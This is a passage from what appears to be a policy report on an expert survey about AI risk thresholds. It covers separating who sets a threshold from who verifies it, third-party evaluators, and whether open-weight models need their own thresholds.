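Much of the disagreement becomes easier to handle if setting a threshold and checking it are separate jobs. The survey's most supported statement was that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56). Experts preferred accredited third parties for the checking (1.28) over state bodies (0.89) or the companies themselves (0.79). A public authority could decide how much harm is acceptable, developers could propose tests that correspond to that level, and an accredited evaluator could run enough of those tests to confirm the result. The experts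 were neutral about a similar division, in which governments set outer limits and companies set individual thresholds, so they might not endorse this one either.

They also disagreed about whether open models need their own thresholds. Respondents from the private sector leaned against the idea (−0.42) and the others leaned towards it (0.52). Developers that publish weights have reason to suspect that a separate threshold could protect large companies from free competitors. But the risks do differ, and evaluators have to finish checking a downloadable model's rating before its release, whereas a hosted model can still be restricted if they find a mistake a week later.
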